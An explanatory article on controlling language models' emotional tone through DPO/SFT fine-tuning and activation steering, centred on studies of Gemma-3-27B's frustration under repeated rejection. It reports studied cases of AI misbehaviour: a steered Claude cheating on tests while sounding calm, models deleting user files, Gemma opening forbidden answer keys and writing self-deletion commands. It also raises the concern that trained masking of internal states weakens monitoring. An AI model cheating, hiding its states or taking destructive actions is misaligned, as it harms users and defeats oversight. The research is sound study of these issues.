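# Fine-tuning and inference-time editing as ways to control a language model's affect: cost, latency and where each change lands

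## What is being controlled, and the two ways to change it

A language model's affect is the emotional tone it expresses, such as distress, calm, joy or anger, and the internal representations linked to it. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything. Developers can change affect by training the model further, often on responses that a model wrote in the tone they want (synthetic data). Or they can use inference-time editing, which changes the numbers the model computes while it generates text, without further training.

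Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, shows why a developer might want to use either method. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave it arithmetic puzzles that have no solution. In one, Gemma had to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without using 150 as an intermediate result, and was told that an answer existed. After each reply, they told Gemma it was wrong. Gemma at first apologised and started again. After more rejections it wrote lines like "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and its worst responses were full of capital letters, broken grammar and rows of crying emojis. A second model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. Gemma's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Over 70% of its eight-turn runs scored 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model tested outside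 Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

The rejections raise scores more than the impossible task does. When the researchers replaced them with neutral messages such as "Continue", scores on the same puzzles stayed flat at about 1.7. Gemma's earlier answers also raise scores. When the researchers kept the rejections but hid those answers from the model, about 14% of responses scored 5 or higher by the fifth turn, compared with roughly 80% when the answers were visible. Distressed text in the conversation therefore makes further distressed text more likely, so a change that prevents the first outburst should also weaken later ones.

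### Expressed affect and internal representations

The Gemma example so far covers only expressed affect, which is the affect that a reader or a judge model can identify in the text. Researchers can also look for affect in a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotion concepts. To check that these directions didn't just track particular words, they wrote a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and varied only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" direction grew more active and the "calm" direction less so. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* guarded against word-matching by using input texts that contain no emotion words and guiding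 the model to express different emotions in response.

The affect a model expresses can differ from its internal affect. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the Claude work, researchers strengthened the "desperate" direction while the model worked on coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. The model cheated more, and in some cases its text stayed composed and methodical throughout. Weakening the "calm" direction also increased cheating, but with obvious capitalised outbursts. Someone monitoring only the tone of the text would therefore sometimes have had no warning of the cheating in the "desperate" experiment.

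The kind of affect a developer needs to change depends on the purpose. A product team mostly cares about expression. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tutoring program that expresses joy at a correct answer, or frustration to signal that a misunderstood concept needs review. Their other examples are customer service, game characters and companion robots.

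Reliability is a harder case. Soligo and colleagues point to press reports of Gemini deleting a user's project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. Lake (2026), in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, described an experiment in which turning up a direction the researchers labelled pain led models to delete a user's family photos. Pain is narrower than affect in general, and the result does not show that the models suffer. But if an internal representation can push a model towards destructive or dishonest actions, the model may act that way even when its tone is calm.

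Another concern is model welfare, the question of whether a model's states could matter morally for the model's own sake. Soligo and colleagues argue that if distress-like outputs reflect genuine internal states, reducing those states could become a moral obligation. Nobody has shown that the outputs do reflect such states. If they do, a change that only silences the expression would make matters worse, because it would remove the evidence and leave the state. Anthropic raises a related safety concern that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the representations in place and teach the model to mask them. Soligo and colleagues did find lower internal signals as well as calmer text after their training, though they doubt that near-zero expression under hostile treatment is clearly the right target.

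### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that passes through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers. Llama-3-70B, the Meta model examined in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), has 80 and represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers.

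A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

new h = old h + the layer's update

The running sum h is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so anything added at layer 30 is available to every later layer. The model converts the final h into a probability for every possible next token.

Weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations, including h, are numbers the model computes afresh from its input text. Fine-tuning changes activations indirectly by changing the weights, while inference-time editing changes activations directly without changing the weights.

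Layers also contain an attention mechanism, which lets the current token draw on information from earlier ones. The model stores this information in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing it at every step. An edit made while the model reads or writes one sentence can therefore still affect the model several sentences later, through the cache.

### The two formulas

The fine-tuning experiments in this field mostly use LoRA adapters. Take a weight matrix W inside a layer, which turns an input x into Wx. The developer freezes W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

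W → W + sBA

Here s is a fixed scaling number. The matrix A compresses the input to a short list of r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B expands the list back to full size. If W is a square matrix 8,192 wide, it holds about 67 million numbers, whereas A and B at rank 64 hold about one million between them. Once the adapter is in place, every input passes through the changed matrix, even when the conversation has nothing to do with emotion.

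What A and B learn depends on the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses, such as calm replies to an impossible puzzle. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response, such as a calm reply, relative to the rejected one, such as a frustrated reply. On Gemma, SFT failed to reduce distress, but DPO nearly eliminated it.

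Inference-time editing works on the residual stream. At a chosen layer, while the model runs, the developer makes the replacement

h → h + αv

where v is a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with an emotion or trait, and α is the injection strength. Researchers usually obtain v by comparing activations on text with and without the emotion. A negative α pushes the other way.

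The size of α means little without the lengths of v and h. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses edits equal to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the length of the original activation. Sofroniew and colleagues also measure strength relative to typical activations, and used 0.5 in their preference experiments, at least ten times as much. Banayeeanzade and colleagues rescale v to length 1 and multiply it by a raw number, so a strength of 5 in their work is not ten times the 0.5 used by Sofroniew and colleagues.

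An adapter adds sBAx, which varies with the input x, so training can in principle produce a large correction after a string of rejections and almost none when a user asks for a recipe. The plain edit adds the same αv to every token it is applied to, so a person or program has to decide when to use it if the change is to depend on context. This is a limitation, but it also lets the operator switch the edit on for one turn and off for the next, which an ordinary adapter does not allow.

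Switching off an inference-time edit does not quite return the model to its earlier state. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models describe two meaningless "zones" with no edit active. They then reran the same text through the model, adding a positive or negative vector only over the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the edit off and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition and only the key-value cache differed, yet in five of the seven models the choice shifted with the strength of the earlier edit. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect, so this result does not explain its spirals.

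### Measuring affect

Any comparison of the two methods depends on how researchers score the result, and each available measure has a known weakness.

Judge models are the most common choice because they can score thousands of responses cheaply. For the frustration score, Soligo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to find the single most negative quotation in a response and rate it. Their instructions counted only explicitly frustrated, angry or distressed language as emotion, not repeated attempts at a problem. When GPT-5-mini re-scored 260 responses, the two judges' ratings correlated at 0.79 and were within one point of each other for 78% of the responses.

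That is decent agreement, but two models can make the same mistake, and some of the highest scores given to calmer models look like mistakes. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, received a 5 for a passage about text-spacing settings, apparently because it contained the word "unbearable". GPT-5.2 received a 5 for a calculus answer in which a radius would have to "expand violently". Errors like these hardly affect an average of 5.5, but once a method has pushed the share of high scores below 1%, a few of them could decide which of two methods looks better. Rating only the worst quotation also gives long responses more chances to score badly.

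Emotion classifiers have the narrower task of identifying which emotion a text expresses. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used GPT-4o as a classifier and counted the share of texts that it assigned to the intended emotion. This count can miss differences in intensity, since mild irritation and fury may both be labelled "anger". They also scored single words with a lexicon that rates each word for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. A lexicon is transparent and repeatable, but it doesn't account for context, so "happy" gets the same score in "not happy" as it does on its own.

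Human ratings come closest to what a product's users would notice, but they are slow to collect, and people disagree about emotional tone. In the same benchmark, five raters, who were also the paper's authors, each compared 200 pairs of texts and picked the text in each pair that expressed the target emotion more strongly. Their agreement was about 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their ranking of the methods broadly matched GPT-4o's, with smaller gaps between methods.

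Self-report means asking the model what it feels, either with a list of emotions to choose from or in free text. This is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. A model prompted to be angry can copy its answer from the prompt. Berg and Kaiser note that a self-report could reflect genuine introspection, surface pattern-matching or a script from training, and the answer alone does not show which. Framing also strongly affects the answers. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, described chatbots that, when addressed as therapy clients, recast their training as a chaotic childhood and their safety tuning as parental punishment. In the same work, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, questions delivered one at a time drew more symptom-like answers than the whole form at once, according to Myle in *Scientists Put ChatGPT, Grok, and Gemini Through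 4 Weeks of Therapy*.

Reading activations avoids some of these problems but creates others. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, or measure how far an activation points along an emotion direction. Soligo and colleagues instead converted Gemma's intermediate activations into scores for about 1,200 emotion words and compared those scores with scores from ordinary conversations. They concede that a "hidden" emotion has no ground truth beyond the sentiment of the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that features unrelated to emotion could influence their vectors. They used neutral text to remove some of that influence but expect some remains. A supposed joy direction may also be mostly a direction for positive sentiment, so *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* tests a plain sentiment direction beside its emotion directions.

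All of these scores need a check on writing quality, because a model that produces only angry words may score well on an emotion classifier and still be useless. Researchers ask judges to rate fluency and coherence, or calculate perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A rise in perplexity when the model is edited suggests less fluent output.

### Prompting as the baseline

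A developer can prompt a model for a tone without training or editing it, for instance by telling it to answer cheerfully or including a few cheerful examples. Prompting requires no access to the weights or activations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found it the most consistently effective method in their comparison, though it was poor at setting intensity. Fine-tuning and editing therefore need to outperform a good prompt, not just an unmodified model.

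Soligo and colleagues reduced Gemma's frustration by adding reassurance to the puzzle prompts, telling the model that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a win. In three-turn conversations, the mean frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2. But 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or higher, a larger share than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families produced without reassurance.

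## Fine-tuning on synthetic emotional data, step by step

Reassuring prompts lowered Gemma's average frustration but did not stop all of its outbursts. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on the calm answers these prompts produced, to see whether it could learn to stay calm without them.

### Building the training data

The researchers put a reassuring passage before each impossible number puzzle and a reassuring line after each rejection. They kept only the conversations in which every response scored 0 or 1, then deleted the reassurance. In the remaining text, Gemma appeared to answer each blunt rejection calmly.

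With the reassurance removed, the same calm answers follow bare rejections, so training makes calm answers more likely after a rejection. If the reassurance had stayed in, Gemma would have learned to answer calmly when reassured, which it could already do some of the time. Gemma generated all of these answers, so nobody had to write examples by hand.

DPO also needs examples of responses to avoid, so the researchers paired each of 280 frustrated Gemma responses, all scoring 3 or more, with a calm response to the same puzzle at the same turn. Most of the frustrated responses were mild, with 185 scoring exactly 3 and only 33 scoring 5 or higher.

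The preferred, "calm" responses weren't very calm either. In one that the judge scored 0, Gemma wrote that it felt terrible for leading the user on a wild goose chase, and more than half scored 1. The typical pair therefore contrasts an apologetic response with an openly frustrated one.

### The two loss functions

A loss function gives a number that training tries to lower. Write x for the conversation so far, y for a response, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to that response. The subscript θ stands for the weights being trained, here the adapter matrices A and B. The standard SFT loss for one response is

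L_SFT = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the part of the response before it, and the sum runs over every token in the response. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Developers often leave the user's words out of the sum, so that the model learns to write replies and not rejections. Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *EmPO*, did this when they trained a model to give empathetic replies to people, an earlier use of the same two methods for a different purpose.

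The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss weights all tokens in the response equally, so a calm phrase, a line of arithmetic and an apology each become more probable if they appear in the examples.

DPO uses two responses to the same conversation, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l:

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

π_ref is the model before training, which developers can run by switching the adapter off. Each fraction divides a response's current probability by its probability before training. The part in square brackets is large when training has made the calm response more probable relative to the frustrated one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Soligo and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how large a change is needed before the loss becomes small.

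At the start the adapter has no effect, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Training might then make each token of a 500-token calm response about 2% more probable, and each token of an equally long frustrated response about 2% less probable. These changes compound over 500 tokens, so the bracket comes to about 20. Multiplying by β gives 2, and the loss drops to 0.13. The pair also has less influence on later updates, because the loss curve flattens as the bracket grows.

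The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If both contain the same apology, training should do little to change how common that apology is. The loss can even fall while the calm response becomes less probable, as long as the frustrated response's probability falls more.

### The recipes and the tests

Both recipes used adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices of every layer, although later experiments showed that adapting only a small group of middle layers was nearly enough.

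| Setting | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 650 calm responses and 500 ordinary ones | 280 pairs |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Adapter rank | 64 | 64 |
| Scaling number s | 2 | 1 |

The 500 ordinary responses came from OLMo's instruction data and were meant to keep the model's general abilities from degrading. SFT used a higher learning rate than DPO and, with batches of eight, updated the weights roughly 290 times, compared with 35 for DPO. SFT's poor results are therefore unlikely to be due to too little training.

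The researchers then collected 4,000 responses from each model. Half came from three-turn impossible puzzles like those in the training data. Another 600 used the same kind of puzzle with aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic rejections, and 200 came from eight-turn conversations. The other 1,200 involved no impossible puzzles and began with simple questions, such as the capital of France, or with requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The training data contained only number puzzles of up to three turns, so most of these categories tested whether the calm carried over to new kinds of conversation.

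### What DPO changed

The average share of responses scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, and frustration fell in every category, including the text questions. The conference abstract for the same study, *Gemma Needs Therapy*, reports a drop from 24.7% to 0.6%. The starting points differ considerably, but both are reductions of more than 97%.

Before training, the highest frustration score for a single response in the eight-turn puzzles was 10. After DPO it was 3, for a response that began, "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!"

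Soligo and colleagues also had a Claude model hold open-ended conversations with Gemma and try to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. Claude had up to 20 turns and a list of triggers, such as moving the goalposts or threatening deletion. DPO lowered Gemma's scores to about the level of Llama-70B and Qwen-32B, though they stayed above those of OLMo and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. This is useful evidence because the triggers went well beyond telling the model it was wrong.

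A model could also become calm by giving up sooner. To check for this, the researchers tested the model on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general reasoning tasks, common misconceptions and EmoBench, which measures emotional understanding. They found no drop in scores.

These benchmarks don't cover every ability that might suffer. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, gave Gemma-3-27B partly wrong solutions and measured how often it noticed or repaired the mistake. After the model was trained towards a joyful character, rejection added 2.11 fewer points of frustration on the 0 to 10 scale, but the model caught only 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% before training. This character training differed from the 280-pair recipe, so the result doesn't show that DPO caused the same damage, but it gives developers a reason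 to test error correction separately after making a model calmer.

### Why did SFT fail?

SFT on the 650 calm responses did not reduce frustration, even on number puzzles. The researchers also tried a "teacher" dataset, which they generated by telling Gemma to act as an expert who enjoys explaining why a puzzle is impossible. Training on it slightly increased distress, especially on the simple text questions. In one WildChat response, the model trained on this dataset described sitting in a monastery of silence before begging for help.

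Soligo and colleagues suspect that length is part of the reason. On puzzles with varied tones of rejection, the original Gemma averaged 447 words per response, compared with 836 after SFT on the calm data, 1,074 after SFT on the teacher data and 433 after DPO. The SFT models also wrote more prose. Words, as opposed to numbers and symbols, made up 49.2% of the original model's responses, 58.9% after calm SFT and 68.5% after teacher SFT.

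The researchers conjecture that longer, wordier responses leave more room for emotional language. This is plausible, particularly since the judge rated only the most negative quotation in each response, but the researchers did not compare responses of equal length. The calm training examples averaged 380 words and the teacher examples 488, while the original Gemma averaged 698 on the same questions. The SFT models learned the prose style of their examples but not their brevity, and it isn't clear why.

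Some outside evidence suggests that length matters. *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, posted by ebt005 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a small, unreviewed experiment on an older and smaller Gemma model. One adapter learned to prefer less distressed responses, while a placebo adapter learned only to prefer shorter ones. After hostile feedback, the distress adapter removed 65.8% of distress language and the placebo adapter removed 34.2%. The placebo's effect may come from shorter answers or from any DPO training on those prompts. The distress adapter also missed the experiment's preset target of 80%, and hostile feedback still affected the model's margin between answer options as much as before. I read this as a reason to control for length rather than as confirmation of the original result.

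Length also had a large effect in the work on empathy. Sotolar and colleagues measured how far a model's replies were from human ones on several empathy scores. Limiting the length of the untrained model's replies reduced the average distance from 1.055 to 0.786. SFT reduced it to 0.773, so shorter replies alone could achieve most of the improvement seen with SFT. Adding DPO after SFT brought it down to 0.701.

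Another explanation is that SFT never shows the model what to avoid. This is true of the loss function and fits the results, but Soligo and colleagues did not test it on its own. It can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers later reduced Gemma's frustration using SFT without any rejected responses.

Shah reports one such success in *Gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*. He collected conversations in which Gemma had given a response scoring 5 or more, kept the string of rejections, and replaced that response with a calm one. He got most of the replacements by asking Gemma the original question without the rejections. After one pass through 1,868 such examples, mixed with ordinary instruction data, no responses at turn 20 scored 5 or more. Before training, 62% and 89% of responses to the two types of question did, although another part of the post gives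 78% and 86%. SFT on ordinary instruction data alone only partly reduced frustration.

The paper that followed, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), compared this method with three others that trained the model's internal activations to match those from the undisturbed conversation. Only this method, which trained on the wording of calm responses, worked. The other three made high-distress responses more common.

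Jhaveri and colleagues used training examples that contained no rejection. They fine-tuned Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated calmly, plus 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a mistake. In the untrained model, rejection had raised frustration by 2.17 to 4.25 points, depending on the setting. Training reduced that rise by 1.78 points with calm narration and by 1.20 points with neutral narration, and the researchers found no significant difference between these reductions. The benefit may therefore have come from practice at solving problems methodically rather than from the emotional tone of the examples.

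The original SFT recipe may have failed where these worked because its calm examples contained many apologies and admissions of struggling. According to the formulas, SFT makes all of that text more likely, while in DPO the apologies appear on both sides of a pair and mostly cancel out. Another possible reason is that the original SFT data contained only conversations that had been calm from the start, whereas Shah trained on situations in which Gemma's responses had stopped being calm. I inferred both explanations from the recipes. Shah also used a learning rate 20 times lower and a much smaller adapter, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the cause.

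One SFT recipe failed on one model, which doesn't show that SFT fails for affect in general. In the benchmark by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, which covers other emotions and models, SFT beat DPO.

### Starting in the middle of a spiral

DPO worked much less well when Gemma was already distressed. Soligo and colleagues took responses scoring 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, and had another model paraphrase the text to remove Gemma's style. They then asked different models to continue. The DPO model's continuations still scored 5 or more 38% of the time. This was better than the original Gemma and about the same as the base model, meaning Gemma before it was trained to act as an assistant. None of the models they tested recovered consistently.

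So DPO makes a spiral less likely to begin, but developers can't rely on it to end one. That could be a problem if a user switches to the trained model partway through a bad conversation, or if it reads a distressed transcript written by another model.

Rewriting the conversation history doesn't solve the problem either. After Gemma's frustration had reached 6 or more, Shah rewrote its earlier responses in calm language and then kept rejecting its answers. Frustration scores climbed back to 5 or higher within five to seven turns. Soligo and colleagues found that hiding Gemma's answers keeps frustration low, but they hid every answer throughout. Shah cleaned the history only once and left the new responses visible, so the feedback loop could start again.

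### Is this only a formatting fault?

*Model Drama*, an opinion post drafted with help from AI models, accepts that the DPO fix is useful but argues that the study exaggerates the problem. It calls Gemma's behaviour a formatting regression that appears when someone keeps telling the model it is wrong. It also argues that Gemma only criticises itself and that the study never connects this to destructive actions such as deleting files.

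The post rightly points out that if a judge can't distinguish firmness from distress, it will overstate the frustration of models that push back. Grok received a 6 for suggesting that the user was trying to manipulate it and asking for an explanation, which looks more like sensible resistance than distress. The DPO version of Gemma also received a 6 for a fairly measured admission of its limits. But this scoring problem can't explain the gap between Gemma and other families, since Gemma scored 5 or more in most of its long conversations and the models outside Google almost never did.

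The conversation's content mattered far more than its formatting. Soligo and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single user message, without the usual alternating chat turns. By the eighth turn, 77% of responses still scored 5 or more, about the same as in the normal format.

The post also calls for a comparison with a smaller Claude model, to rule out size as the cause. Soligo and colleagues largely answered this question with a different experiment, which compared base and assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, all with about 30 billion parameters. They gave each model the neutral opening of a response that had later become frustrated. Gemma's base model expressed high frustration in 2% of cases and its assistant version in 6%, while the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo never did. Google's later training of Gemma is therefore a more likely cause than the model's size,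 although the researchers couldn't examine that training directly.

To test how rejection affects Gemma's actions, Jhaveri and colleagues gave it either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then a chance to break a rule, such as by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after rejection and 49% after neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. Fine-tuning with neutral narration reduced misbehaviour by 16.3 points on the same conversations, but the trained model also misbehaved less after neutral replies, so most of the improvement was not specific to rejection.

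Shah told Gemma that it could issue a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. By turn 20, Gemma had written the command in 49% of conversations about mathematics puzzles and 36% of those based on WildChat requests. It almost never wrote the command when the user accepted its answers instead. The instruction links frustration to deletion, which may have suggested the behaviour to Gemma. After Shah's fine-tuning, the rates fell to 0% for the puzzles and 1.6% for the WildChat requests.

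So rejection affects what Gemma does as well as how it writes. The criticism that the evidence is narrow still holds. Jhaveri and colleagues found no effect on a separate arithmetic task, and all these experiments use artificial, repetitive feedback.

### Replications and later models

The distress is now fairly well established in Gemma-3-27B. The follow-up studies by Shah, Gautam and Jhaveri all reproduced it using different judge models from the original. They aren't fully independent, because David Demitri Africa supervised or co-wrote all three. They also used their own training methods, so they support the claim that fine-tuning can reduce Gemma's distress but don't confirm the specific result for 280 DPO pairs. Soligo and colleagues tested DPO only on Gemma-3-27B. They found similar but more coherent self-criticism in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, but couldn't try DPO on those models because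 Google has not released the weights.

Gemma 4, Google's next open model, appears to have much less of the problem. In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, another project that Africa supervised, Dhoot and Shah put it through the same kind of rejections. Its frustration rose over the conversation but stayed far below Gemma 3's, and it never chose to delete itself. When the first six responses were replaced with frustrated ones, Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, but Gemma 4's frustration scores dropped sharply and stayed below 5.

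This suggests that changes a developer makes before release can prevent spirals and help a model recover from them. Soligo and colleagues had argued that this would be much better than adding a fix afterwards. Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed, and Google may have only trained the model not to voice frustration. However, Gemma 4's written reasoning stayed dispassionate even as its replies became more frustrated, the opposite of what we would expect if it were hiding frustration from the user. But the error bars were wide, and written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what happens inside a model.

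## Editing activations, step by step

Google could change Gemma 4 before releasing it, but a developer who has only the finished model and doesn't want to retrain it can edit its activations. Like fine-tuning, this commonly relies on synthetic data, since it uses example texts that a model often writes. But a basic edit needs no training. The developer runs the model on the examples, records its activations and subtracts the average for one set of examples from the average for another.

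### From two words to thousands of stories

The method grew out of activation addition, which dates from 2023. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) is a later version of that work. In the best-known example, the researchers ran a model on the word "Love" and then on "Hate", and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer. They multiplied the difference by an injection strength and added the result to the activations near the start of a new prompt. When the prompt was "I hate you because", the edited model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

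The results on film reviews were more modest. When the task was to continue a positive review in a negative tone, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 39.5% of the time with the edit, 26.5% with a prompt and 20.7% with neither. The edit also raised perplexity from 17 to 29, while the prompt barely changed it.

"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than emotion, and a single pair gives no way to average out the other differences, so later researchers use many more texts. Several 2026 studies follow a method from Anthropic, whose researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, about 205,000 in total. They ran the model on each story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, because the emotion may not be apparent before then. Next they averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all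 emotions. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the topics' effects should mostly cancel.

The researchers found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in Claude's activations on unemotional dialogues, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. This made the measurements less noisy from one token to the next, but the main findings held without this step.

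The recipe also works on a smaller scale. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, used 125 stories for each of 23 emotions and told the story-writing model not to name the emotion. *The Geometry of Yes*, a blog post about sycophancy, used 50 topics and 600 neutral stories to extract emotion vectors from Gemma-3-27B and a Qwen model.

In Anthropic's study, Claude both wrote the stories and processed them. Other researchers usually have one model write the stories and another process them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used Claude to write the stories and a Gemma base model to process them, and cautions that the vectors describe emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. A sadness vector made this way could also carry some of Claude's literary habits.

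If the vector is meant for a chatbot, replies may be a better source than stories. Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, had each model answer each scenario twice, once neutrally and once with a target emotion. They kept only the pairs in which a judge model scored both answers well. Because both answers concern the same situation, subtracting one answer's activations from the other's removes much of the subject matter.

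### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations contain only four numbers. At the chosen layer, two joyful texts and two neutral texts produce these averages:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Joyful text 1 | (4, 1, 5, 2) |
| Joyful text 2 | (2, 3, 5, 0) |
| Neutral text 1 | (1, 2, 1, 0) |
| Neutral text 2 | (−1, 2, 1, 2) |

The joyful mean is (3, 2, 5, 1) and the neutral mean is (0, 2, 1, 1), so

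v = (3, 2, 5, 1) − (0, 2, 1, 1) = (3, 0, 4, 0)

The second and fourth numbers vary between texts, perhaps because of their topics, but their averages are the same in both groups, so they are 0 in v. The length of v is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing v by 5 gives a vector of length 1, (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0).

Suppose the model is answering a new message and its activation is h = (1, 1, 0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, assume this is the last layer and only two tokens can come next, "wonderful" and "fine". The score for "wonderful" is the sum of the first and third numbers in h, and the score for "fine" is the sum of the second and fourth. The function σ from the DPO loss turns the difference between the scores into a probability.

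| Strength α | Edited activation | Score for "wonderful" | Score for "fine" | Probability of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% |
| 1 | (1.6, 1, 0.8, 1) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 2 | (2.2, 1, 1.6, 1) | 3.8 | 2.0 | 86% |

Each unit of strength moves the gap by 1.4. The first unit adds 33 percentage points to the probability and the second adds 26, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. A real model has many thousands of possible tokens and usually has more layers after the edit, so researchers can't calculate the effect by hand like this and have to measure it in generated text.

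### Choosing a baseline, a layer and a strength

The example subtracts a neutral average, whereas Anthropic subtracts the average of all emotions, and this choice affects what the vector contains. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, used a neutral baseline and found that even the happy and sad vectors pointed partly the same way. Their cosine similarity was 0.32 in the best case, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions.

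Jeong suggests that small models may represent emotions differently from large ones, but the choice of baseline could explain some of the overlap between emotion vectors. If all emotional stories share something that neutral text lacks, such as dramatic prose, subtracting a neutral baseline leaves it in every vector. A joy vector made this way may therefore make text more emotional in general as well as more joyful. Subtracting the mean of all emotions instead removes the shared part. The vectors then add up to zero, so if there are 20 of equal length, the average cosine similarity between pairs must be −1/19 for any model.

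Jeong also compared vectors from stories the model wrote with vectors from passages it read. Writing separated the emotions better in all seven comparisons. In the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the average similarity between emotion vectors was 0.36 for writing and 0.67 for reading. But the writing method used ten stories per emotion and an activation from the middle of each story, while the reading method used three passages and the last token. Either difference could account for part of the gap.

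Researchers disagree much more about which layer to use. Jeong found the clearest separation halfway through SmolLM2's 24 layers, and very little a quarter of the way through or at the end. Anthropic mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. Yong and colleagues trained a classifier at every layer, found that the last layer's was the most accurate, and edited only that layer. Niranjan, Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Conversations*, chose layers 2 and 3 of Llama-3.1-8B.

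These studies used different tests to choose a layer. Jeong measured how far apart the emotion vectors were, and Yong and colleagues measured how well a classifier could tell emotions apart. Niranjan and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if activations from an emotionally fitting text replaced those from a flat one. This test is the closest to steering because it estimates the effect of changing activations. But it scored single words, such as "devastating" after a sentence about floods, and a layer that affects one word may not be the best layer for a whole reply. Niranjan and colleagues' edit raised measured joy in supportive replies only from 0.125 to 0.135.

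It is safer to try several layers and strengths and compare the text they produce. The activation addition researchers ran a grid search, usually over layers 6 to 24 and strengths from 3 to 20. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) used human ratings of emotional intensity and text quality as well as classifier scores. The search has to be repeated for each new model because neither the best layer nor the right strength reliably carries over.

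### Other ways to find the vector

*On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) compares texts that express one emotion with texts that express others. Instead of averaging the differences, it uses their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. The sign of that direction is arbitrary, so someone has to check whether adding it raises or lowers the emotion.

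Yong and colleagues also use principal components. They subtract each emotion's average shift from the individual shifts, remove the largest directions of variation that remain, and take the largest direction left over as the emotion vector. The first step is puzzling because the average shift they subtract is exactly what the difference-of-means method would keep. The remainder could still point towards the emotion if some replies were much more emotional than others. Adding the vectors did raise average emotion scores in all three models, but the reason isn't clear from the formulas alone.

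Probes are another source. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

probability of joy = σ(w · h + b)

Only the probe needs training, which sets its weights w and constant b so that it can distinguish joyful texts from the others. The developer can then divide w by its length and use the result as the steering vector. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* does this with Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, so the method doesn't depend on synthetic data.

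A sparse autoencoder takes more preparation. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

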